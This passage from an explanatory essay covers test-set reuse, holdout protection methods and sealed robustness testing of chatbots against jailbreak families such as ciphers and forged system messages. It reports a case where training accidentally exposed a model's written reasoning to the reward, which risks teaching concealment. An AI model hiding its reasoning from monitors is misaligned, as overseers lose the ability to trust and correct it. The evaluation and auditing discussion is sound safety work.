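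The inflation can be much larger when each score influences what the developer tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 features, none of them related to the label. The analyst followed a common procedure, with no intention of cheating, and kept the features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the test set.

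Someone who intends to cheat can go further, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows for machine-learning contests. A contestant repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 400 questions and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 58%. The majority vote would score about 81% on those questions and about 50% on new ones.

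### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Both papers propose ways to reuse a test by releasing less information about it. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 88%. A version that scores 89.5% gets back "88%", so its developer can't tell whether it was slightly better or worse. A version that scores 90.5% gets back "90%", because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. Another variant sets the margin according to the chance error in the difference between the new version's score and the previous best.

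When Blum and Hardt applied this variant to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, the ranking hardly changed. Under an attack they designed, the variant kept the bias small, while the scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong.

Dwork and colleagues' method is the reusable holdout. Here the developer asks about a model, and a program compares the model's average score on the training set with its average on the test set:

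1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training score.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A developer whose models rarely overfit can therefore ask a great many questions, because most answers reveal almost nothing about the test set.

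Both methods assume that the test items are independent draws from the distribution the developer cares about. They protect against fitting the particular items, but not against learning what kind of items they are. If the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each contestant, it also needs each contestant to have only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

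A further problem with the reusable holdout is that nearly every question in a robustness test will use up budget. A question uses up budget when the training and sealed scores are far apart, and they usually will be, because a sealed attack family is supposed to differ from the training data. The custodian could instead compare the sealed score with a prediction from the development test, since the proof holds wherever the comparison score comes from.

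Neither proof gives a useful guarantee for a small test, such as one with 400 items. With 50 submissions, the Ladder's bound at 95% confidence still allows an error of more than 40 points on a test of that size. The reusable holdout would need about five million items to answer 50 questions to within 5 points with a budget of one. Real errors should be far smaller than these worst cases, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings successfully in their simulation.

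She can get a usable guarantee from a simpler rule, under which the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass or after five tries. Suppose the model must have a true accuracy above 90%, and the pass mark is 374 out of 400. A model at exactly 90% reaches that mark about 1% of the time. Over five tries, the chance that any inadequate model passes is then at most about 5%, even if the developer changes the model after every failure. This follows from an argument Dwork and colleagues use, which counts the possible sequences of answers. Before the first pass every answer was "fail", so there is only one possible sequence and the developer has learned very little from it. Despite the strict mark, a model with a true accuracy of 95% passes about 93% of the time.

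### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much this had inflated the scores. For ImageNet, these were the validation pictures because, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, the labels of the official test set are not public. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection and labelling procedures to produce 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet (ImageNetV2) and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

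They considered three possible causes: tuning on the old test, a difference between the old and new pictures, and chance. Chance could explain only about a point on ImageNet. If tuning were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. In fact they lost slightly less. For ImageNet, the results fit a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

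AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. A gain of 10 points on the old test therefore corresponded to about 11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost as well as they had on the old test, so the new pictures were probably a little harder than the old ones.

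The size of the drop is less certain than the ranking. Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two sets using the share of annotators who agreed that a picture showed its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure this share exactly for a single picture, and that the measurement error biased the match.

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019), Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári tested for overfitting without collecting new images. They shifted test images slightly to make a classifier fail, then weighted the failures so that the estimated error should equal the ordinary error if the classifier didn't depend on the test set. They detected overfitting to the training images in two well-known ImageNet classifiers, but found no sign of overfitting to the test images.

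The broadest evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the contest, and their scores on a private part decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Most contests showed little or no overfitting, even though some had tens of thousands of submissions. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

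Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps. In three of these, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 items. In another, the organisers had not divided the items randomly. The fifth had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 items, though they want broader evidence before recommending it in general. As with the people in the brain-activity contest, a developer should count attack families, because 4,000 jailbreaks from two families are a small sample of the ways to attack a chatbot.

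Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for these reassuring results. If researchers use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are roughly following the Ladder without knowing it.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, and think distribution shift may be the more pressing problem. They have good evidence for large tests of ordinary accuracy. But Kaggle withholds the test labels, so contestants can't train on their failures as a chatbot's developer can. In most competitions, the private part of the test set also came from the same source as the public part. A contestant who learned something about that source did better on both parts, which looked like real progress when the scores were compared. In a robustness test, the developer has to prevent this kind of learning.

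### When choosing on the test changes the conclusion

Research on domain generalization shows how much that kind of learning can matter. Researchers in this field train a model on data from several sources so that it does well on data from a new source. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common set of tests for domain generalization methods, and compared nine methods on seven datasets. They trained each method with 20 randomly chosen settings and picked the best setting in three ways.

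The choice mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in the training sources but has a different relationship to it in the test source. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for finding features that work the same way in every source, which should keep a model from relying on colour. The table gives the accuracy on unseen sources.

| How the researchers chose the setting | Ordinary training | IRM |
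|---|---|---|
| Validation pictures from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out each training source in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation pictures from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A reader would conclude from the first row alone that IRM is useless here, and from the last row alone that it is a large improvement. Averaged over all seven datasets, ordinary training leads 67.0% to 66.0% with the first way of choosing, and IRM leads 69.2% to 68.9% with the last. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, without which ordinary training leads 70.7% to 69.0%.

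Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the setting on one part of the test source and measured accuracy on another, so the 70.2% was not a lucky score, and the chosen model really does classify that source better. But a developer without pictures from the test source would not have known which of the 20 settings to pick. Testing on new items from the same source would reveal the 3.4-point inflation from selecting among 50 equal models, but revealing this problem requires testing on a different source.

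*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that choosing settings on the test source favours methods with more settings to adjust, because those methods have more ways to fit that source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider results obtained this way a valid benchmark. They ask researchers who report such results to label them clearly and limit access to the test source. They also ask researchers to treat the procedure for choosing settings as part of any method they publish.

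Holding out the test source has a drawback, however. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that models with high accuracy on validation data from the training sources often did badly on the test source, probably because the same misleading clues work in both training and validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses such validation data to prevent leaks, but doubts that it is the best guide.

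A development test from a different source isn't always better, as the middle row of the table shows. It helps only if it differs from the training data in much the same way as the inputs the model will later receive. A developer who chooses a chatbot version by its resistance to long-conversation attacks may therefore pick one that is weak against ciphers. Using several families of attack in development reduces this risk. If the sealed score is still disappointing, it is a better estimate than the development score of how well her whole procedure, including how she chooses versions, handles new kinds of attack.

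### Auditing for leaks

Developers can also train on a held-out signal by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes several cases. Redwood wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning away from the reward, so that training doesn't teach concealment. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, or attempts at a task. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

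Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much these errors changed the models. Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly for other reasons. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning. Still, the errors went unnoticed across several models, and a similar error could just as easily expose a signal that a safety case does depend on.

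Redwood suggests checking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If a leak affects a share q of episodes, the chance that n random episodes include at least one affected episode is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 100 episodes has a 99.98% chance of detecting a leak that occurs in 8% of episodes, but only a 1% chance if it occurs in 0.01%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the rarer leak, she would need to check about 30,000 episodes. These figures assume that she recognises a leak when she sees one, so somebody has to tell her which information should be absent.

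A program can test 30,000 episodes, which nobody will read by hand. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and recomputing the reward. If the reward changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the reasoning has leaked into the reward. Redwood roughly estimates that noticing the 8% leak should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

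Leaks also tend to be concentrated in certain types of training environment. A comment under Redwood's post quotes a statement that one leak was confined to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few science and engineering environments. An auditor should therefore sample each type of environment separately, and also sample the last part of training, where Redwood thinks exposure may have more influence.

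A sealed test set needs a similar audit. Someone outside the training team should search the training data for the sealed items and close variants, check who opened the files, and ask what the team heard about earlier results. A remark in a meeting that "the model still fails on ciphers" is enough to change what people train on next, and a search of the data would not reveal that remark.

### Replacing spent tests

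A sealed set can no longer serve as a held-out test once it has reached its limit of uses, its contents have leaked, or the developer has trained on the failures it revealed. She can then use it for development testing or training. The developer should have the next sealed set ready before she opens the current one. Otherwise, if the model fails, she will have nothing to test the repaired version on, just when the pressure to reuse the old set is greatest.

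An outside organisation makes a better custodian than a colleague whose project depends on the release. It can hold the items, count the uses and return only the result both sides agreed on. To keep the items out of the company's usage logs, the custodian should run the test on a machine it controls. If the company won't hand over the model, the custodian should get a written commitment to delete the logs. Even with that commitment, it should replace the most important items after a test through the company's interface.

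Keeping a test set held out conflicts with fixing the failures it reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers send a released chatbot 1,000 harmful requests in cipher each month, and 30% succeed. If the developer refuses to train on ciphers to preserve her test, she can still measure the failure well, but users will obtain about 300 harmful answers a month. For a serious and exploitable failure like this one, she should withdraw the model or repair it, even if the repair means the test is no longer held out.

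The developer can reduce the loss in two ways. If the custodian tells her only that the chatbot fails on ciphers, and keeps the prompts sealed, she can write her own ciphers for training. The sealed prompts can still be used to test whether the repair works on ciphers she didn't write, though ciphers are no longer a family of prompts that is new to the chatbot. She could also block ciphers with a separate filter and leave the chatbot's weights unchanged. The sealed set would still be a fair test of the chatbot alone, but not of the chatbot with its filter.

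The argument for leaving a failure out of training is stronger when the failure is mild or appears only in a model nobody outside the company can use. It is strongest for alignment tests, where training may hide the problem without fixing it.

### A template for the report

A reader can judge a robustness result only if the developer says how she got it. The example in the last column is invented.

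| Item | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | All attack families, public datasets and generators used in training, and what she knows about the starting model's data | Stories, false identities and forged system messages; the starting model's data are unknown |
| Selected on | Every test that influenced settings, stopping or the choice of version, and the number of versions | Long conversations; 12 versions |
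| Novelty | Whether the test used new instances, new targets, a new family or an adaptive attack | New family: fixed ciphers by outside authors |
| Attack budget | The attacker's access, attempts per request and computing power | Replies only; one attempt on each of 300 requests |
| Number of uses | How often anyone has run the test, including on versions that failed | First use, with a limit of three |
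| Result and uncertainty | Counts before and after training, with a confidence limit | Before: 180 of 300 attacks worked. After: 0 of 300, so up to about 1% at 95% confidence |

The first row of the example has an acknowledged weakness. Nobody knows what data the starting model was trained on, so the developer can say only that ciphers are new to her own training. She should also report the drawbacks of that training, such as refusals of harmless requests, alongside its benefits.

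The limit in the last row is the highest true success rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks. If each attack independently works with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. For n trials, the limit is approximately 3/n, so no successful attacks in 3,000 trials would give a limit of about 0.1%. If some attacks work, she needs a different formula. With 6 successes in 300, for example, the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%.

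The trials must be independent. Ten attempts on each of 30 requests also make 300, but attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case they count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Reusing the test set also weakens the claim. If the first version of a model failed the test and a second version then stopped all 300 attacks, confidence in the 1% limit falls from 95% to 90%, because an inadequate model has had two chances to pass by luck.

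The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test, so the developer should report an adaptive attack as a separate result, with its own budget.
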